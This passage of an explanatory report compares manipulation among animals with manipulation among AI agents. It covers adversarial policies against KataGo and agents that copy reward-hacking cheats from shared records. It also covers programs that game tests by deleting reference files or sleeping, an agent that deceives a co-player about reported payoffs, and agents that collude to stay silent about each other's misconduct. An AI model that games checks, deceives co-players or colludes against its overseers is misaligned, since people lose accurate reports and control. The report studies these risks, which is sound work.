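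In a very large population, selection changes the baseline but not the slope. If the slope is positive, so that the two players gain or lose together, the baseline rises until the population is generous. If the slope is negative, the baseline falls towards mutual defection. Strategies that ignore the co-player's moves, such as always defecting, have negative slopes.

Small populations can get stuck in extortion. Suppose one of *N* extortioners with a factor of 3 mutates and gives in slightly more, so that it gains 1 unit in each match and its opponent gains 3. Each extortioner meets the mutant in only one of its *N* − 1 matches, so its average gain is 3/(*N* − 1). The mutant therefore gains more than the others only if *N* is greater than 4. More generally, extortion is stable against such mutants only if its factor exceeds *N* − 1. For extortion to be stable in a population of 100, each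 extortioner would have to take more than 99 times its co-player's surplus.

For AI agents, *N* is the number of candidates competing to be copied, which may be far smaller than the number of copies in use. A developer who plays two candidates against each other and keeps the winner has a population of two. That favours extortion, because an extortioner never scores less than its direct opponent. Scoring each of a hundred varied candidates on its matches against all the others would favour generosity, if the candidates' payoffs start out positively linked.

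Extortion also helps populations in the model move from defection to cooperation. Extortioners and defectors score 1 against each other, so extortioners can spread among defectors by chance. Once they are common, mutants that cooperate more do better. When Hilbe and colleagues excluded strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. Generosity has the same weakness as tit for tat, because unconditional cooperators can spread through a generous population by chance.

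### Shared genes and shared rewards

Biologists expect less conflict between relatives. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share the genes behind a trait, and it is 1 for clones. Liu, West and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of manipulative cheating*, modelled how relatedness affects manipulation in groups such as ant and bacterial colonies. They use "manipulation" more narrowly than this report does, for coercion that harms its target.

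Each individual in the model divides its effort. It puts *z* into its own reproduction, *x* into manipulating others and *u* into suppressing their manipulation, and the rest goes into producing resources for the group. Its fitness is its share of the group's output multiplied by that output:

[*z* + (1 − *u*′<sup>*b*</sup>)*x*<sup>*a*</sup>*z*′ − (1 − *u*<sup>*b*</sup>)*x*′<sup>*a*</sup>*z*] / *z*<sub>mean</sub> × (1 − *z*<sub>mean</sub> − *x*<sub>mean</sub> − *u*<sub>mean</sub>).

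Primes mark the average among the other members. The second term in the square brackets is the reproduction the individual takes from others, and the third is what others take from it. When the exponents *a* and *b* are below 1, extra effort brings diminishing returns.

Suppose four individuals each put 0.4 into reproduction and nothing into manipulation or suppression, and each has a fitness of 0.6. If one of them puts 0.04 into manipulation and *a* is 0.5, it takes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 from the others. Its share rises by a fifth while the group's output falls from 0.6 to 0.59, so its fitness becomes about 0.71. Manipulation is therefore worthwhile among strangers. But if the four are clones, they all carry the gene for manipulation. What they take from one another cancels out, and the wasted effort lowers each one's fitness to 0.56.

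Liu and colleagues found that selfishness, manipulation and suppression all decline as relatedness rises. Suppression declines partly because there is less manipulation to suppress.

The outcome is less orderly when there are several ways to manipulate, each needing its own defence. With two such mechanisms, relatedness below 1/6 and moderately diminishing returns, selfishness and manipulation rose and fell in cycles, in one case lasting about 815 generations. The cycles disappeared when individuals could recombine their traits. Developers usually copy an agent whole, as an asexual organism copies its genes, so copied agents would lack this source of stability. In another simulation, new kinds of manipulation arose one after another, and each spread until a matching defence appeared. Recombination did not prevent these waves.

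Identical AI agents may still manipulate each other, even though their relatedness is 1. Relatedness matters in animals because how well a gene spreads depends on its success in every body that carries it. An ant that helps her sister become a queen, for example, helps their shared genes reach the next generation. But an AI agent's reward does not automatically include what its copies receive.

If one copy of an agent bargains for a buyer and another for a seller, every extra dollar on the price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. Agents from the same family already work on opposite sides of such deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for the company's employees, Claude models acted for both buyers and sellers. They completed 186 transactions worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. We can't tell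 from these figures whether the agents manipulated one another.

Researchers can set up total conflict between copies of the same model. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five parties negotiate over five issues, and the same model normally plays all of them. Four of the parties can benefit from an agreement. The fifth aims to block any deal, and its threshold for accepting one is higher than the best score it can get.

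The shaping experiment of Garcia Segura and colleagues is more direct evidence that a common origin offers little protection against exploitation. The shaper and its victim began as copies of the same model. Their weights diverged during training, and the shaper exploited the victim despite their shared starting point.

The one-round prisoner's dilemma shows what would have to be shared. Let an agent cooperate with probability *p* and its copy with probability *q*, and let training raise the agent's own reward plus *r* times its copy's. The slope with respect to *p* is then

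−(1 + *q*) + *r*(4 − *q*).

If *r* is 0, the slope is always negative and the agent learns to defect, whether or not its opponent is a copy. If *r* is 1, the slope is always positive and the agent learns to cooperate. Between these values, *r* must be above 1/4 for the agent to move towards cooperation with a copy that always defects, and above 2/3 with a copy that always cooperates. In this game *r* plays the role of relatedness in biology, but a designer sets it separately from the weights.

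Agents with identical weights can learn to cooperate if training takes into account that changing the weights changes both players. Then *p* and *q* are the same number, the reward becomes 1 + 3*p* − *p*², and its slope, 3 − 2*p*, is always positive. A naive learner ignores this effect even when its co-player is a copy.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, describe basic multi-agent training as self-play, in which an agent always faces the latest version of itself. They trained several open language models with a standard method in three games, including the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all of them. They also describe a variant that gives every agent the sum of all agents' rewards, which corresponds to *r* = 1.

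The biological conclusion therefore applies to copies only when they share a reward. Copies working for one developer on the same task may share one, but two copies negotiating for rival companies don't.

### Practising on a copy

Animals are partly protected because manipulators must practise on live targets. A bird that takes cover at a false alarm can become warier of the caller. If the target dies, as an anglerfish's prey does, the population loses a gullible individual, which favours the less gullible ones. When an AI manipulator practises on a private copy of its target, the original learns nothing from the attempts, and there is no selection against its weakness.

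Suppose only one in a thousand tricks works on a particular target, and the target becomes suspicious after ten failures. A manipulator that must practise on the target has about a 1% chance of finding one that works. If it can practise on a copy instead, and reset the copy after each attempt to erase what the copy learned in context, it can try 10,000 tricks and will almost certainly find one that works. It can then use that trick on the original at their first meeting. Weis and colleagues used a similar method when they trained an extortioner against a frozen agent that adapted within each game.

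In an early demonstration, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They point out that anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. They first trained the adversary against older versions of KataGo, which were available because its developers had published its whole training history.

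Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After they blocked that trick with a simple rule, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This second adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it was trained with only about 14% as much computation as KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. The adversary was not a strong player in general and lost to human amateurs.

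Practising against a copy of one program helped little against others. The same adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An adversary trained against an early version of KataGo also did poorly against later ones. People could generalise the trick better than the adversary. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

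KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the repaired program never lost to the original adversary. They then trained the adversary against the repaired version, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose to as much as 92%. A different adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not legally capture one in return.

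Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender through nine rounds of attack and repair. The final version beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games against it. Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's did not remove the weakness either. A defender can use copies of itself to look for weaknesses, but in these experiments an attacker could still win by finding one variant of the attack that the defender had not learned to stop.

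Later work with language models shows that an agent practicing against an opponent doesn't always find a way to exploit it. Piche and colleagues trained agents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that tended to cooperate too readily, and the agents learned to exploit it. They then trained an agent against a fixed opponent that cooperated but punished greed. That opponent had learned through Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that Duque and colleagues used in their simulated economy. The agent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate instead.

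Go has a winner and a loser, so a player gains from finding any weakness in its opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some fixed strategies have no weakness to exploit. Against tit for tat, for example, no player can average more than 3 points a round in a long match, however often it has practised, and it gets 3 by cooperating. People who copy an agent with such a strategy can therefore do it little harm by practising against the copy.

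Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also practise manipulating it unobserved. If copies run only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for repeated attempts and repair the original before the manipulator uses what it has learned.

### What spreads from copy to copy

Copies of an AI agent lack the variety of a splitfin population, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them in the same situation. A developer can also repair every copy it controls with one update, though it can't reach copies that other people have downloaded. Resistance would spread more slowly among splitfins. If 1 female in 1,000 carried an inherited form of resistance that gave her 10% more offspring, resistant females would need about 73 generations to become the majority.

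Copies can also pick up behaviour from one another without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit honest work or report the fault, but its instructions forbade code written only to pass the test. Most experiments used copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and only 7% of those copies cheated when working alone.

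Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated with no examples to copy. Vaid traced this in further tests to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

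Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed work cheated. The example still showed them how to pass the test. Far more agents copied the same cheat when the record marked it as accepted.

The cheating agents gained nothing from being copied, so this is contagion rather than manipulation. A manipulator could still exploit it by planting an example, as Vaid did in most of the experiments. When the cheater also recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, about the same as the 54 of 84 who cheated without the message. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. But warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, when 82% of warned agents still cheated.

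In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The habit lasted only while the earlier exchange stayed in the agent's context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Susceptibility also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a team of different models might pass on a cheat less readily than a team of copies.

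Training can make such influence permanent, even through data that seems unrelated to the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to share the preference. In their experiments, this happened only when the two models had the same base model.

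A common origin matters because of how gradient steps work. Suppose teacher and student start with two weights, *a* and *b*, both at 0. The trait is the value of *a*, and the output on an unrelated task is 2*a* + *b*. Training the teacher to show the trait raises its *a* to 0.1, which also raises its output on the unrelated task to 0.2. The student then learns to match that output. Its gradient step is proportional to 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so a step size of 0.1 moves its *a* to 0.04 and its *b* to 0.02. The student has acquired part of the trait while training only on the unrelated task.

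If a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, small changes and suitable training move it in a direction that partly agrees with the teacher's own change, though not every trait is guaranteed to transfer. In a model with different starting weights, the same outputs may depend on the weights differently, so there is less reason to expect agreement.

More recent experiments have made the effect look broader and less predictable. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher model to cheat at computer chess, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, number sequences partly transmitted a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female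 names and for none with male names.

A shared origin strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia language models and varied what teacher and student had in common. When both started as the same model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar drop when the student comes from a different model family. Numbers written by a Qwen model that preferred cats led another Qwen model to name cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent.

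The channel may be too fragile for a manipulator to rely on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer depended on LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, and vanished when they trained every weight. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions. Tang and colleagues later obtained transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not essential, but their result doesn't show that the effect survives a change of prompt.

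Unlike opponent shaping, subliminal learning doesn't work through the student's reward. An agent whose outputs end up in a co-player's training data could change that co-player without making any behaviour more profitable, so the co-player couldn't protect itself by refusing bad bargains. Two copies that bargain for rival companies are especially open to this influence because they come from the same model, even though their interests conflict.

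## Reading a co-player's code compared with reading its behaviour

A manipulator that has a copy of its target can learn how the target responds by trial and error. If it can also read the target's code, it may be able to work out the response without any trials. Animals can't read each other's decision rules. A dog's opponent sees the bared teeth, which may be a bluff, but not the process in the dog's brain that determines whether it bites or backs off. But a program can receive its co-player's decision rule as input.

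Reading a co-player's code makes mind-reading easier, which could make exploitation easier too. But it also lets agents make conditional promises that others can check.

### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Suppose each player in a game submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and outputs a move. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of such programs that neither player would gain by replacing.

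In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players submit programs that can read each other's code. When players choose their moves directly, either one can switch from cooperating to defecting and get 5 instead of 3. Now suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the remaining copy defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even though there is no second round in which to retaliate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player facing a program that always defects can't get more than 1.

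*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and traces it to work from the 1980s. CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text and ignores behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two groups of programmers each wrote their own version, the versions would defect against each other forever.

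Readable code can also enforce an unfair deal. Suppose program A cooperates with probability 7/11 against program B, B always cooperates with A, and both defect against every other program. A averages about 3.73 and B about 1.91, the same as the extortioner and its fully cooperative victim get in the repeated game. B's owner has no reason to replace B, because any other program would get at most 1 against A.

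Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, which is 1 in this game.

### Cooperating with unfamiliar code

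Barasz and colleagues describe a less fragile program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its co-player will cooperate with it. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, however that program is written.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a suitable formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot can use it to prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both FairBots cooperate. A practical version searches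 only for proofs up to a certain length, which works if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could get 5 by defecting against them. A variant called PrudentBot also requires proof that its co-player would defect against a program that always defects. Unconditional cooperators fail this test, so PrudentBot defects against them, but it still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. An unconditional cooperator among PrudentBots would get 0, so unconditional cooperators can't gradually replace PrudentBot as they can replace tit for tat.

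Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, so Cooper and colleagues study programs that run their co-player's code instead of proving things about it. If two programs each had to simulate the other before moving, neither would finish. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program cooperates with some small probability without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its co-player and copies the simulated move.

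Suppose the probability is 0.1. When two of these programs play each other, each starts a chain of nested simulations, about nine deep on average. The chain ends when a simulated program cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each program above it then cooperates too. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 5 points in a tenth of its games and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.4. It would get 3 points per game by cooperating.

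This method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the number grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then reach nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of those outcomes.

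### When it pays to be readable

Female splitfins and naive learners can be exploited because they respond predictably. FairBot also responds predictably, and anyone can read its code, but a manipulator that reads it still can't exploit FairBot. The manipulator can get a payoff of at most 3, and only by cooperating.

An agent can even gain by giving up its secrecy. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider a player who can change what its program does without the other program detecting it. They prove that, in any equilibrium where each player submits a single program, this player's move must be the best reply to the other's move, which in the prisoner's dilemma is always to defect.

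Suppose A can read B's code but B can't read A's. A's owner could secretly replace a cooperative program with one that defects, so A defects in equilibrium. B's owner does better by defecting as well, and both get 1. If A's owner published A's code, both could get 3. Even though A is better informed, it is worse off than it would be with mutual access, because it can't make a believable promise.

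In other games, being the only readable player can be an advantage. In the game of chicken, if a program is written to go straight whatever happens, a co-player that reads its code must swerve to avoid a crash. The readable program plays the role of the slow-adapting leader described earlier, and the reader plays the follower.

When only one player can read the other's code, it gains an advantage if the code reveals something it can use. If a buyer's program is set to pay up to $100, a seller that reads it can ask for $99. If one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which, a player following a fixed rule that its opponent can read loses every time. Choosing each hand with equal probability would protect it, because the code would reveal only the odds. The adversary that beat KataGo showed that exploitation doesn't always require reading the code.

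### Whether learning finds these programs

People designed all the cooperative programs described so far. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested whether agents would learn similar behaviour by themselves. Each agent had four probabilities: how often it simulated its co-player, and how often it cooperated without simulating, after seeing simulated cooperation, and after seeing simulated defection. The agents played a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent got 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 40 and its partner got 0. They updated their probabilities after each game.

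Agents that used the shaping method LOLA learned to cooperate. After 1,000 updates, the higher-scoring agent in each pair averaged 29.19 and the other 28.74. Naive learners had the same ability to predict each other but ended up defecting.

Cooperation didn't last among naive learners even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's program. Each agent's partner nearly always returned cooperation, so the agent earned slightly more reward by cooperating without checking its partner first. But as the agents checked less often, they had less reason to cooperate, and cooperation began to decline after a few hundred updates.

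Weis and colleagues' agents also ended up defecting when the researchers told them exactly whom they faced. Knowing a co-player's rule leads to cooperation only if each agent responds to it in a way that makes cooperation worthwhile for the other, and learns to keep doing so.

Transparency helped less in chicken. When one agent looked further ahead than its co-player at how the other would learn, it averaged 33.00 and the co-player averaged 9.80. When both agents looked far ahead using the original, simplified form of LOLA, both went straight, as LOLA agents did in Lu and colleagues' tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, looking further ahead than the co-player brought no such advantage.

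### Language models that read code

Until recently, programs could make little use of unfamiliar code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. The top three programs ignored the code and moved at random, though luck affected the results because each pair played only once.

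Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84.2% of the time when they had also scrambled every other name in the code. Strategies that involved chance were significantly harder to predict.

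Imperfect prediction can support cooperation. Suppose a program reads its co-player's code, predicts its move with 88% accuracy whichever move it is, and cooperates only if it predicts cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a co-player that cooperates averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, and one that defects averages 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. Cooperating has the higher average payoff when accuracy is above 5/7, or about 71%. However, predicting a program that is itself reading another program is harder than the researchers' test, so 88% may be too optimistic.

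Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on one language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's current code. The agents then saw the results and their opponents' code, and wrote new versions, ten in all. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

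The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. In a simulation where more successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, while the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to rely on variants of tit for tat, which respond only to past moves. The agents still used the opponent's previous code, which they could study between versions, but once they had a record of play, they had less need for programs that analysed code during the game.

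Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to read a co-player's code, write a program in response and improve it using test results. In three small coordination games, the programs quickly reached the highest possible joint payoff. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together, performance was unstable and dropped in the later stages. The players' interests were aligned in every game, so the experiments did not test whether such agents would exploit each other.

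Agents can also read plain-language descriptions of one another's strategies. In Glass's experiment, one player decides whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. Each player's strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents and applies the deciding player's rule. Nine strategies played both roles against one another and themselves. The winning strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always kept everything came last.

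Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. Under this formula, sharing lowers the deciding player's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the other's by about 3.43, so being shared with once makes up for sharing about five times. A cooperative strategy therefore loses a lot if others mistake it for a selfish one, which is a strong reason to write it clearly. The experiment also favours openness because the language model holds every player to its document, whereas a company could publish one policy and follow another.

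### What readable code leaves hidden

An agent reading a co-player's code has to know that the code it sees is the code that will run. Even then, no general method can determine from a program's code what it will do in every case. The code may also contain little of the decision rule. A few clear lines might send the situation to a language model and carry out its answer, in which case the rule is in the model's weights.

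Weights are far harder to read than ordinary code. Lin and colleagues argue that one neural network can't usefully take another's weights as input, though they didn't test this. A network may have billions of weights, and different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a layer of ten interchangeable units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change what the network does. A program that looked only for an exact match would recognise just one of these versions.

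Exact copies of a model avoid this problem, because checking that two files are identical doesn't require understanding them. Agents from the same developer could in principle apply the copy-only rule to their weights. They would also have to compare their instructions, since two identical models may be working for rival companies.

If an agent can't interpret its co-player's weights, it can still observe how the co-player behaves in tests, relying on outward cues as an animal does. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can behave well on the test inputs and differently on all others. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

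Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives readers a kind of evidence between code and behaviour. But training that targets this reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does, as Google reported in October 2026.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Agents will often know only part of how a co-player works, so Duclaux and colleagues investigated how much an agent needs to know to cooperate. They used eight simple programs in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and its partner got −1.

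When the programs could read all of each other's code, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had partial cooperation and some had none. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, and every population reached full cooperation. The most important program for this result was a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used it with probability at least 1/9.

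The researchers next replaced the code with a signal that gave each program only the probability that its co-player was each of the eight programs. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the co-player's identity that the signal removed. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how likely it had to be that the co-player was one they would cooperate with before they cooperated.

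Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how similarly the programs behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 with the same signals and 0.07 with signals based on how similar the programs' code was. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency.

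The exact thresholds matter less than the general pattern. Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer to an open question in logic about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The eight programs are also far simpler than language models, and both players always had the same level of access.

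Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger. Suppose two AI agents are meant to report each other's misconduct. Each gains by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means staying silent, which harms the people relying on the reports. If the agents can read each other's code, each can commit to staying silent on the condition that the other does too.

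The same applies to the two firms in the earlier pricing example, whose algorithms couldn't respond to each other and always ended up charging low prices. Suppose instead that each firm submits a readable program that charges the high price only if the other program is an exact copy. If both do so, each earns 8 under that example's payoffs, and a firm that switches to any other program earns at least 1 less. High prices are then an equilibrium even in a single round, at the expense of the firms' customers.

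## Evolved fitness compared with aims set by designers

Each pricing program in that example pursues one firm's profit because the firm chose that aim, but the firm could have chosen the two firms' joint profit or its customers' savings instead. Splitfins cannot choose their aims in this way, because each fish's fitness is its own. A male gains from a mating even if the female loses food because of his tail band. If a mutation made females put males' matings ahead of their own meals, those females would leave fewer young and the mutation would disappear.

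Close relatives have nearly the same interests, as do two birds that breed only with each other for life. But no animal can decide to make its partner's fitness its own, so conflict is normal between unrelated animals, and harmony requires a special cause such as lifelong monogamy. Between AI agents, either conflict or harmony can be normal, depending on what their designers reward.

### Giving each agent a stake in the other

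Suppose the designers of two agents add *w* times the co-player's payoff to each agent's reward. (This *w* has nothing to do with the weights inside a neural network.) In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's reward becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + *w* |

Cooperating is better against a defector if *w* is above 1/4, and against a cooperator if *w* is above 2/3. These are the same thresholds found earlier for copies, and they apply to any two agents, however different their code.

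Below 1/4, defecting is better whatever the co-player does, just as in the original game. Above 2/3, cooperating is always better, so the dilemma is gone. Between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent does best by doing the opposite of its co-player.

In the middle range, a designer who gives agents partial concern for each other can produce very unequal results and may make one agent easier to exploit. At *w* = 1/2, an agent gets 4.5 if both cooperate, 5 if it alone defects, 2.5 if it alone cooperates and 1.5 if both defect. This is a version of chicken, so if one agent can commit itself to defecting, the other does better by cooperating. Even naive learners end up with one agent giving way. If one starts with a 50% chance of cooperating and the other with 60%, both become more cooperative at first. Once the second agent's chance passes 2/3, the first does better by defecting. The first ends up always defecting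 and the second always cooperating, so they score 5 and 0 in the original payoffs.

Giving the co-player's reward a weight of 1 doesn't end manipulation either. An agent that foresees how its co-player learns will still steer it, but only in ways that raise the pair's total reward. For example, the agent would use a trick that gained it 3 points and lost its co-player 2.

Designers can also give agents a stake in each other's rewards by having them transfer part of their own. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) proposes binding agreements to transfer part of all future rewards, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) looks for the largest share agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. If each of two agents keeps a share *s* and gives the rest to the other, the effective weight is (1 − *s*)/*s*. In this prisoner's dilemma,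 cooperation is always better if *s* is below 3/5, so each agent must give away more than 40% of its reward.

In other games, agents with a partial stake in each other's rewards partially cooperate, instead of one exploiting the other. Suppose two agents each have one unit to keep or put into a common pool, which they split equally. The pool multiplies each agent's early contributions by 1.6 and its later ones by 1.2. By the formula in the 2025 paper, both agents contribute everything if they keep less than 60% of their rewards. If they keep between 60% and 80%, both make only the early contributions. In the prisoner's dilemma, when agents keep shares in that same range, one defects while the other cooperates.

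### Where the designer's choice runs out

Each agent usually has its own designer or owner, and the owners may be rivals, as when two copies of one model bargain for competing companies. Suppose two owners care only about the original payoffs, and each must set its agent's weight *w* to 0 or 1. An agent always cooperates if *w* is 1 and always defects if *w* is 0, so the owners face the same prisoner's dilemma that their agents were supposed to escape.

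A binding transfer avoids this trap because it applies to both sides. Each owner gets 3 with the agreement and only 1 without it. But somebody has to enforce the agreement, and an owner who could secretly keep the whole payoff would be tempted to.

The reward may also fail to measure what the designer wants. *The artificial life lesson*, on the blog adaptivesoftware, describes well-known cases from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. One evolved program deleted the file that the test checked against, and the test then gave every program a perfect score. When the researchers limited processing time, another program scored well by sleeping forever.

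A stake in the co-player's payoff has the same weakness, because the designer has to measure that payoff. Suppose *w* is 1 and the designer relies on the co-player's report of its payoff. Honest cooperation brings 3 + 3 = 6. An agent that defects but deceives its co-player into reporting the usual 3 gets 5 + 3 = 8, so a stake meant to make the agent care about its co-player gives it a reason to deceive.

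Even a correct reward doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue. Suppose an agent trains with *w* = 1, but only against co-players that always cooperate. It gets full reward whether it has learned to help everyone, to cooperate with agents that resemble its training partners, or to copy its co-player's last move. These tendencies produce different behavior only when it meets an unfamiliar co-player. Animals, too, pursue things other than fitness itself. A female splitfin pursues things that look like larvae, which is why the male's tail band works on her.

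All three objections identify limits on what a designer can achieve, but none shows that conflict is inevitable. Some writers on AI risk go further and claim that competition will act on AI agents much as natural selection acts on animals, however carefully designers choose the agents' rewards.

### Markets as natural selection

Evolution by natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how fast variants spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI agents will meet all three conditions because companies will adapt agents to different tasks, base new agents on old ones or imitate a competitor's, and adopt those that perform best. His example of evolution without genes is web browsers, where Chrome's rivals came to imitate it as Internet Explorer declined.

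Hendrycks expected this process to favour selfish agents, meaning agents that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will generally do better, and others will copy it. He compared this with male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate again, and among which a gene for sparing all cubs would soon die out.

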